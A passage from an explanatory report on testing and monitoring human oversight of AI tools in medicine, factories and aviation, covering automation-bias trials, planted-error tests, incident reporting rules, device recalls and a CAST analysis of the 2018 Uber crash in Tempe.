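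A factory can use the same approach with physical props. Suppose an operator must check that a robot cell is empty before restarting the arm. Testers could disconnect the arm's power, put a dummy behind a pallet, set the AI display to show the cell as clear, and see whether the operator presses the restart button. They should run the test near the end of a shift with production behind schedule, when operators are most likely to skip the check.

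Testers also need to plant false alarms, such as marks on healthy scans. Otherwise, a radiologist who reports a bleed on every scan would get a perfect score.

### Keeping rare errors rare

People look harder for things that they expect to find. If half of the AI's answers in a test are wrong, the participants soon notice and begin to check everything, which says little about how they would behave when the AI is almost always right. But the rarer the errors are, the more cases the testers need. The table shows what it takes to present 300 misses by the head-CT tool to radiologists who each read 50 scans a day:

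| Share of scans with a miss | Scans needed | Radiologist working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400, as in real use | 120,000 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 20 | 6,000 | 120 |
| 1 in 2 | 600 | 12 |

At the real rate, the test would take one radiologist about 11 years. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test at a rate such as one in 20, and a smaller part at a much lower rate to see how far performance drops. The assessor can then reduce the credit accordingly.

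Testing is easier at the brake factory because about one in 100 of the callipers its re-checker sees is already cracked. Testers could add 100 cracked callipers over a year and only double the usual rate.

Testers can also plant errors in people's daily work, as airport security does when its X-ray machines add images of weapons to scans of real bags. This keeps the workload and the rarity of errors realistic. A hospital using this method would have to ensure that the system reveals each planted error before anyone treats a patient based on it.

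### Weighting the results by severity

Like accuracy, a count of caught errors ignores how serious each error is. In a hypothetical test of two screen layouts, a missed large bleed leads to death or serious injury 50% of the time, compared with 5% for a missed small one.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Large bleeds missed | 2 | 6 |
| Small bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| Total missed | 12 | 8 |
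| Expected deaths and serious injuries | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Radiologists miss fewer bleeds with layout B, but twice as many patients die or suffer serious injury. Testers should decide how much weight to give each outcome before they see the results, because someone who already knows which layout won can usually find weights that justify choosing it.

### What happens when trained doctors get wrong advice

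Training is the most obvious remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors had already completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers offered half of the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

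According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, their final choice and the next steps they proposed. Doctors who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received some erroneous advice averaged 73.3%.

These averages differ by 11.6 points, but the researchers report an adjusted gap of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of how far apart the groups would be if they were alike in other respects that affect the score. It is larger than the simple difference, which suggests that the group with erroneous advice had a slight advantage in those other respects and that the simple averages therefore understate the damage.

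The 14-point loss understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in that group was correct. If the correct advice did no harm, the whole loss comes from the other three cases, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger still among those who did.

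The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether these doctors would have done better with no advice. The AI's recommendations also contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. But many of the doctors followed bad recommendations even though they knew how language models go wrong and were free to ignore the advice. An assessor should therefore give little credit for a training certificate by itself.

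In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a warning cue. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, and again put serious errors into the recommendations for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each case. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

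Physicians with the cue scored 7.6 points higher. The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be negligible or large. The physicians saw both parts of the cue together, so it is unclear which part helped. The results don't establish that the cue undoes about half of the 14-point loss, because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

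The traffic light also depends on models that may share ChatGPT's mistakes. If all three accept a wrong diagnosis, the physician sees a green light beside it, which could be worse than no light. A provider that wants credit for such a cue should test it on errors that the checking models miss.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues cast doubt on many developers' hope that an AI which explains its answers will be easier to check. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported that systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

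A much larger study appeared in the journal Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points:

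| Shown with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. People seem to have treated them as a reason to agree with the AI rather than using them to check it.

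The overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI made two errors in 12, written explanations raised average accuracy by 7.7 points, the largest gain of the four. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had reacted the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and the answer alone by 3.0. A test report should give separate results for right and wrong AI answers, so that an assessor can recalculate the average for the error rate expected in service.

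Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease. Wrong AI answers hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that medical expertise protected them. That may be partly right, since 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. But without the AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not have fallen far. Testing whether experts resist bad advice requires cases that they usually get right on their own.

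The study also varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy, but among physicians who got written explanations, seeing the AI first raised the share of "deferential" participants by 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. This measure is crude, because a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would misdiagnose both of two cases the AI got wrong 78% of the time, and could easily count as deferential.

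The result still somewhat supports a rule that radiologists read each scan before they see the tool's marks. A hospital planning to use this rule should test it as a separate study arm, because its own staff may benefit less.

### Do overseers learn from the AI's mistakes?

An overseer who discovers that the AI is unreliable might become more careful. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians had the chance to discover that an AI was unreliable. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. The AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as hardly sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

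| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Hardly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness as physicians judged it, out of 100 (high / low sensitivity) | 70 / 51 | 68 / 47 |
| Correct answer | 50 for both | 0 for both |

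In the first experiment, the physicians withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 patients with the "hardly sensitive" label, so six or seven fewer patients recovered. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients without that label and believed it worked.

The AI caused only part of this. When 70% of patients recover anyway, people easily credit the drug, whatever an AI has told them. The difference between the two groups of patients, about 20 points in both experiments, shows the AI's influence. The physicians had no medical history and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. But most of them still believed the labels after 60 patients, which is worrying.

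Other research is more hopeful about feedback, though it starts from a discouraging result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan. It found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combinations tended to fall short on decisions and showed more promise on creative tasks.

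Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the review. A typical study had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only ten studies told participants the right answers in any condition. When people got explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range includes no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways.

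The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study received feedback, but it did not help them much. One likely reason is that each recovery depended partly on chance, so no single patient's outcome could prove a label wrong. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. A radiologist who sees a follow-up scan the next day gets much clearer feedback.

A test should give participants the same feedback they will get at work. If testers reveal the right answer after every scan, but the hospital never tells its radiologists what they missed, the test will make the safeguard look better than it is.

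Vaccaro and colleagues' result does not mean that people do worse with AI than without it. Berger and colleagues also report that combining the two beat either alone when the human was better than the AI, and fell short when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will be the better one on more tasks. People will more often lower average accuracy by overruling its correct answers, even if they remain valuable for catching a few dangerous errors.

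### Breast screening, the best evidence of benefit

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

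| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They include the cancers that screening missed, so their number is an approximate measure of the failures an assessor most wants to know about.

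Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. That difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. The evidence is stronger that screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers without more false alarms, and that it reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

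This trial is stronger evidence than any of the experiments with planted errors because it involved real patients and radiologists doing their ordinary work, and it also compared the new way of working with the old one. It does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's misses, so another hospital cannot use it as evidence that oversight works in a different workflow. For example, a clinic that let the AI clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist would need a new trial.

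### How many errors to plant

Suppose that an overseer misses a share *p* of the AI's errors. The chance of catching all of *n* independent planted errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect result would be even less likely, which is why the 3/*n* rule of thumb works. For the head-CT tool, which misses 50 of 1,000 bleeds, it gives:

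| Planted errors | Upper limit on the miss rate if radiologists catch all | Upper limit if they miss one | Bleeds per 1,000 that both could still miss if radiologists catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.05 |

If radiologists miss no more than ten of 30 planted errors, the provider can claim that dependence is no worse than high. To claim full independence, with a miss rate of 5%, the provider needs a test with 60 planted errors and no misses. A provider can therefore earn some credit with a small test, but each further reduction in the assessed risk takes more testing.

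The rule assumes that the results are independent, but results from the same person are usually correlated. Ten radiologists who each face 30 errors produce 300 results, but a careless radiologist may miss many more errors than a careful one. If two results from the same radiologist have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction divides the 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The test is then equivalent to about 77 independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%. Recruiting more radiologists is therefore usually better than giving each one more scans.

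The limit also applies only to errors like the planted ones. Testing radiologists on three thousand faint bleeds doesn't show how they would respond if an update made the tool swap two patients' results. The limit doesn't stay valid forever either, because people who rely on a tool for years may lose some of their skill.

### Why these tests cannot reach aviation's strictest targets

In an invented example, an AI that helps to fly an aircraft makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the pilots are the only safeguard. The number of planted errors that the pilots must catch, without missing any, depends on how severe the resulting failure would be:

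| Severity of the failure | Target per flight hour | Share of errors that pilots may miss | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

A determined manufacturer could run the test for a major failure. For a catastrophic failure, the test would take 150 years in a simulator that operates 4,000 hours a year and presents five errors an hour. Pilots who face an error every 12 minutes would also be far more alert than pilots who face one every 1,000 hours, which is the realistic rate. At that rate, the test would take three billion hours.

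More simulators would shorten the wait, but they would not make the pilots more reliable. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers missed more than half of the AI's errors. Pilots may do much better with a well-designed warning, but nobody should expect them to miss only one error in a million. If their true miss rate is one in 100, a larger test will only measure that rate more precisely.

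A manufacturer can still meet the target for catastrophic failures by adding technical safeguards, such as an independent conventional program that blocks dangerous commands. If the program lets through one error in 10,000, and its failures are independent of the pilots', the target allows the pilots to miss one in 100 of the errors that reach them. The manufacturer then needs to test the pilots with 300 planted errors instead of three million, but all 300 must be errors that the program would let through.

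## Finding and investigating failures in service

No test covers every error or stays valid as people's habits change, so the organisation that uses the system also has to notice failures in service, decide which ones deserve attention and find out why they happened.

### What to record

An investigator should be able to reconstruct a decision from the records months later. For the head-CT tool, a hospital would need at least the following:

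| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's output, score and software version | An update changed the tool's behaviour | The log may contain a mark that never reached the radiologist's screen |
| The radiologist's reading before and after seeing the marks | The tool changed the decision | A busy radiologist may enter a careless first reading just to unlock the marks |
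| Overrides and the reasons for them | Errors that the radiologist noticed | It leaves out the errors that nobody noticed |
| Time to decide | Skimming | A scan left open during a phone call looks like careful reading |
| Near misses, and who caught them | Whether a planned safeguard worked or the patient was lucky | Staff who fear blame report few of them |
| Scans outside the operational domain | Use on children, or with an untested scanner | The tool may not recognise that a scan is unsuitable |

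*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) also proposes that hospitals track the number of outputs that nobody has dealt with and the share of wrong outputs that people followed. That share is the conditional miss rate in the joint failure formula, so it is the most informative measure of oversight.

A study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya comes close to measuring how often clinicians accept harmful AI advice. Reviewers found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of them (58%) ended up in the final record. That rate is roughly equivalent to "high dependence" on the nuclear industry's scale. The model also helped, fully removing an existing risk in 118 visits. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events related to the AI. A clinic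 that counted only injuries might therefore not have noticed how often its staff accepted harmful advice.

### Why high agreement proves little

The easiest figure to collect is how often people agree with the AI, but near-total agreement can mean either a good AI or an inattentive overseer. In this invented example, two hospitals each use a head-CT tool on 10,000 scans, and every override is correct:

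| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 20 | 125 |
| Errors that radiologists override | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement with the tool | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 105 |

A manager cannot distinguish the hospitals using only the overrides and the agreement rate. Rereading a random sample of scans helps only a little, because a sample of 300 on which Hospital B's radiologists agreed with the tool would contain about three errors.

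Checks with planted errors work better. Suppose each hospital adds 60 realistic errors to the year's scans. Hospital A's radiologists catch 58, and Hospital B's catch 10, or one in six. If Hospital B's radiologists also catch one in six of the tool's real errors, their 20 overrides mean that the tool made about 120 errors and they missed about 100. This estimate is rough because so few errors were planted. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 215, and it would be higher still if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones. Even so, Hospital B now knows it has a serious problem.

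A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be poor or staff may distrust a good one. The hospital has to check how many overrides were correct.

### Setting alarm thresholds in advance

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks companies to plan their monitoring before an AI system enters service, as part of what it calls continuous safety assessment. The company first identifies the data it needs to record. It then sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check whether its design assumptions still hold. The data should cover accidents, near misses and any trend that might be eroding the safety margin. EASA suggests repeating the original safety analysis with data from service to see whether the system still meets its targets.

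Suppose the safety assessment for the aid that sequences arriving aircraft assumed one dangerously small gap per 10,000 proposals. An airport with 6,000 arrivals a month would then average 0.6 such gaps a month. If the provider investigates whenever a month has three or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the true rate rises fivefold, the threshold will be reached in about 58% of months, so the provider will probably notice within two months. With a threshold of two gaps, the provider would detect the rise sooner but have false alarms in about 12% of months.

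If the provider counted only the gaps that controllers correct, it would leave out the ones they miss. The provider should therefore use separate software to check every proposal against the spacing rules afterwards.

Aviation also has an established procedure for acting on warning signs. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on their designs, and report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions. If the authority concludes that a condition is unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive that sets out what operators must do and by when. EASA expects better methods for AI to emerge from experience in service, but there is still little such experience.

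### Which failures organisations must report

Most failures that monitoring finds stay inside the organisation. The law requires a report to the authorities only above certain thresholds, which differ by sector:

| Rules | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | An incident or malfunction of a high-risk system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days |
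| EU Medical Device Regulation | A device incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health | 2 to 15 days |
| US device reporting, for manufacturers | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| EU aviation occurrence reporting | An occurrence that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | 72 hours |
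| US workplace safety rules | A worker's death, or an injury that leads to hospital admission, amputation or the loss of an eye | 8 hours for a death, 24 hours for the others |

The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, covers events that lead to harm, not near misses. The reporting deadline depends on the incident's severity and type, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template to help providers prepare for August 2026, when the reporting duty was due to begin. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers have since postponed the rules for those, so providers may have little to report before December 2027. For medical devices, Article 73 as adopted in 2024 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, because device law already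 covers injuries.

The man whose bleed both the tool and the radiologist missed survived because a nurse noticed that he was drowsy. Under a harm-based rule like the AI Act's, his case would not be reportable. Under device law it might be, since he could have died. But a manufacturer that promises its tool will find 95% of bleeds could argue that missing one of the other 5% is normal performance rather than a malfunction.

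Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that some AI problems do not fit well into the FDA's idea of a malfunction. A device's performance may get worse because the patients change, or it may work poorly for one group while its average performance looks fine.

Aviation's reporting threshold is the best suited to oversight, because it covers events that endangered people without hurting them. European law also protects staff who report their own honest mistakes. The workplace rules are the least suitable. If a camera fails to detect a worker, who then jumps clear of the robot arm, a US employer does not have to report it.

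### What the reports leave out

The largest gap in reporting is errors caught by luck. A nurse who catches one may not know that the hospital uses an AI tool, so she has no reason to connect the error with it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, in which 16% described harm and only 4% near misses. Near misses should normally outnumber injuries, so people probably don't report most near misses.

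Reports also don't show how many times people used the device. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, which covers a group of heart devices, notes that this figure is missing from MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. Without it, an assessor cannot tell how worrying a number of reports is. Five reports about a tool that has read 1,000 scans may be alarming, even though fifty about a tool that has read ten million may be reassuring. Hospitals could supply the number of scans, since their systems already count them.

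Reports on AI devices also lack much of what an investigator needs. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on FDA-cleared AI devices. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not say whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the family or the manufacturer's notes indicated that the device was not involved. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues caution that this does not mean the products are bad, because their makers may report more diligently.

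### What recalls of medical devices show

Medicine has the most evidence, because the FDA publishes recalls as well as reports. Three studies of AI devices on the US market found similar recall rates:

- 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3%, in Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*
- 43 of 903, or 4.8%, in Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*
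- 40 of 691, or 5.8%, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

A recall may only mean that the manufacturer corrects the software, and some updates that fix a fault are never called recalls. Recalls therefore give only a rough idea of how often AI devices fail, and even less of an idea of how often overseers fail.

Problems tend to appear soon after clearance. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls of the 60 devices, and 43% came within a year, about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link between missing clinical evidence and recalls, and that link could be due to chance.

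Their result on use is more relevant to oversight. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported "usage" problems (39%), compared with 3.6% of the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, the risk of recall was about three times as high, though the uncertainty ranges from no difference to almost eleven times. Ren and colleagues write that such problems most often "triggered" recalls, but their data show that usage reports and recalls often concerned the same devices, not that one caused the other. As with "use error", what counts as a "usage" problem depends on what the manufacturer expected.

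*Benefit-Risk Reporting* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues, including scans that went missing or went to several patients. A radiologist's careful reading of other scans cannot make up for one that never arrives.

### The reports about AI in surgery

A Reuters investigation, reprinted in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), shows how hard such reports are to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about the system, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, during its roughly three years on the market without AI. After the maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports in about four years. At least ten people were injured, according to the reports, and two patients who had strokes are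 suing.

That is about nine times as many reports per year. But if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation did not change. Publicity and lawsuits can also encourage people to report. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says that the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The company is right that a report alone cannot prove the cause, but this lack of proof does not show that the AI is safe. An assessor would want the number of operations before and after the change, and recordings of what the surgeons saw.

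Reuters also found 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one such event. It told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents, and told Reuters that some involved problems with the display of data rather than the AI. These explanations may describe the same events, since the display may have confused users. Even if they don't, an overlooked rhythm may be a failure of both the device and its user.

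### Factories and aircraft

Evidence from factories is much thinner. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) mentions deaths associated with AI in manufacturing, healthcare and transport but gives no figures. Injury records help little because they usually describe the injury and the object that caused it. "Struck by robot arm" could mean that a neural network failed to detect the worker, that somebody had switched off a light curtain, or that the robot had no AI at all. A factory that wants to learn from such accidents has to keep the camera images and the AI's output from the minutes before each one.

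Aviation has good reporting rules, but they cover hardly any AI because regulators have so far kept machine learning out of the most critical functions. A lack of accidents involving machine learning is therefore no evidence that pilots and controllers oversee it well. Older automation, such as that on the 737 MAX, provides better lessons.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on a tool may get worse at doing the task themselves, which makes them less effective as a safeguard and leaves the hospital exposed when the tool breaks down. Ringstad and colleagues list this among the risks of introducing AI, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin say it has not been measured well. They also cite research in which doctors responded less and less to repeated computer prompts during colonoscopies, though this could be fatigue or irritation rather than lost skill.

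Normal records cannot separate the radiologist's skill from the tool's help. The hospital would need to measure how well radiologists read without the tool before introducing it, and again at intervals with new scans of similar difficulty. By a standard calculation, it would need about 430 scans with bleeds in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed bleeds from 5% to 10%. Ten radiologists would each read 43, plus enough healthy scans to keep the test realistic. Few hospitals would do this every year, but several could share a set of scans and pool their results.

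### Sorting failures by severity

An organisation that records all of this will find more problems than it can investigate. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt a four-level severity scale from a US military safety standard and give each level a fixed response. The head-CT examples are illustrations:

| Level | Response | Head-CT example |
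|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop automated processing and escalate at once | An update attaches results to the wrong patients |
| Critical | A person reviews the result before anyone relies on it | The tool misses a large bleed |
| Marginal | Check a sample from time to time | The tool finds the bleed but outlines it badly |
| Negligible | Handle automatically or postpone | A mark appears in the wrong colour |

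Boston and colleagues tried the scale on software that audits financial documents, using artificial data. The scale assigned 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic monitoring. That would save a lot of work, but sorting cannot help with failures that the monitors miss. In this test, they could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the software's parts fitted together hid the difference.

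The level should reflect what a failure could have caused. European aviation authorities already classify occurrences this way, by the worst accident that was likely to follow and how effective the remaining safeguards were. By that standard, the near miss with the drowsy patient deserves almost as much attention as a death. Organisations also need to watch for patterns among minor findings. A hundred badly drawn outlines in a week, each trivial on its own, may mean that a scanner has changed and the tool will soon miss a bleed.

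### Looking past "human error"

Concluding that an overseer should have paid more attention explains little about why they missed an AI error, even if it is true. Investigators can easily reach this conclusion, but it supports only retraining or dismissal, which would leave the next person with the same screen, workload and tool.

A better investigation first reconstructs what the overseer could see and do at the time. For the head-CT tool, the investigator would replay the scan as the radiologist saw it, with the tool's marks appearing when they did, and find out how many other scans were waiting. Several other radiologists could then read the same scan, mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing what happened to the patient. If half of them also miss the bleed, carelessness is a poor explanation for the first radiologist's miss.

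The investigator then asks why the situation arose. Ringstad and colleagues' three groups of factors make a useful checklist. Technical factors include drift and gaps in the training data. Interaction factors include relying too much or too little on the AI. Organisational factors include unclear roles, poor training and too few resources for maintenance.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), a method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, goes further. It treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard, and has five steps:

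1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard, and establish the events without assigning blame.
2. Map who or what was supposed to control the hazard, including managers and regulators.
3. For each of them, find out what they did or failed to do, what they knew, and why their actions made sense to them.
4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or safeguards that eroded over time.
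5. Recommend changes and check later whether they worked.

### A worked example: the Uber crash in Tempe

A road accident shows what the method adds, because investigators documented both the AI and its human overseer in unusual detail. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It did not use CAST, but its findings fit the method well. The hazard is a car on a collision course with a person, and several parties were supposed to control it:

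| Who or what | What went wrong | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian | Its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded her earlier track whenever it reclassified her |
| Emergency response | The software waited one second after recognising the emergency | Uber wanted to avoid harsh braking for false alarms and relied on the operator |
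| The car's original automatic brakes | They did not act | Uber disabled them while its own software was driving |
| Operator | She was looking at her phone until about a second before impact | She was alone on a monotonous task, and the software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Uber's managers | They rarely checked recordings of how operators behaved | The company had no adequate process for managing safety risks |
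| State of Arizona | It did not review the safety of the tests | It had no approval process for such tests that focused on safety |

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. An investigation that stopped there would have missed that the safeguards depended on each other. Uber had weakened the automatic safeguards because it counted on the operator, and it had also removed a second operator who could have noticed that the first was distracted. Her inattention was a latent failure that managers could have found in their own recordings before the fatal crash.

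The analysis also changes the remedy. Uber removed the one-second delay, kept the car's own brakes active instead of disabling them, and put a second person back in the car. Replacing the operator would have left all three problems in place.

CAST does not estimate how likely an accident is or rank its causes, so an organisation can end up with a long list of recommendations and no order of priority. It also depends on managers letting investigators examine management decisions. Some critics worry that spreading the explanation across a system lets individuals avoid responsibility, but investigators can describe the operator's conduct accurately without treating it as the whole explanation. In the Tempe case, the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while the NTSB addressed its safety recommendations to regulators, a national association of vehicle administrators and Uber.

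## Deciding what to do when the system falls short

An assessor decides by comparing the assurance level a system needs with the provider's evidence. If the evidence is sufficient, the assessor accepts the system. If it supports only part of the intended use, the assessor can restrict the system to that part. Otherwise the provider has to redesign the system, or the assessor refuses it.

The right response depends on whether the system performs badly or the provider merely lacks evidence that it performs well. Suppose the hospital decided in advance that its radiologists and the head-CT tool together may miss no more than 20 of 1,000 bleeds. As before, the tool misses 50 and the radiologists wrongly dismiss 9.5 of its correct marks. To stay within the limit, they can overlook at most 10.5 of the tool's misses, or 21%. In a test with 60 planted errors, they overlook 12, or 20%. The best estimate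 is therefore 19.5 missed bleeds per 1,000, just within the limit. But the test is consistent with a miss rate of 30%, which would mean 24.5 missed bleeds.

More testing would not help much. If the radiologists' true miss rate is 20%, the provider would need more than 4,000 planted errors to show that it is below 21%. If the rate were 5%, about 30 would usually be enough. It is therefore often easier to improve a system that barely meets its target than to prove that it does.

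| Remedy | Head-CT example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operational domain | Stop using the tool on scans from an old scanner | Those patients lose any benefit from the tool |
| Less authority for the AI | Stop letting the tool decide which scans radiologists read first | Urgent cases may wait longer |
| More time or a second reviewer | Have a colleague reread every scan reported as clear | About 950 hours of work a year |
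| Full independent verification | Have a radiologist read every scan without seeing the tool's result | The tool saves no reading time |
| Conventional monitor | Add a program that rejects scans with missing images | It cannot detect a missed bleed |

### Restricting what the AI does

Narrowing the operational domain works best when failures are concentrated in one part of it. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 bleeds are on scans from an old scanner. The tool misses 20 of these, and the radiologists overlook eight of the 20. If the radiologists read the old scanner's images without the tool and miss five bleeds in 100, as they usually do, the expected number of missed bleeds across all 1,000 falls from 19.5 to 15.7.

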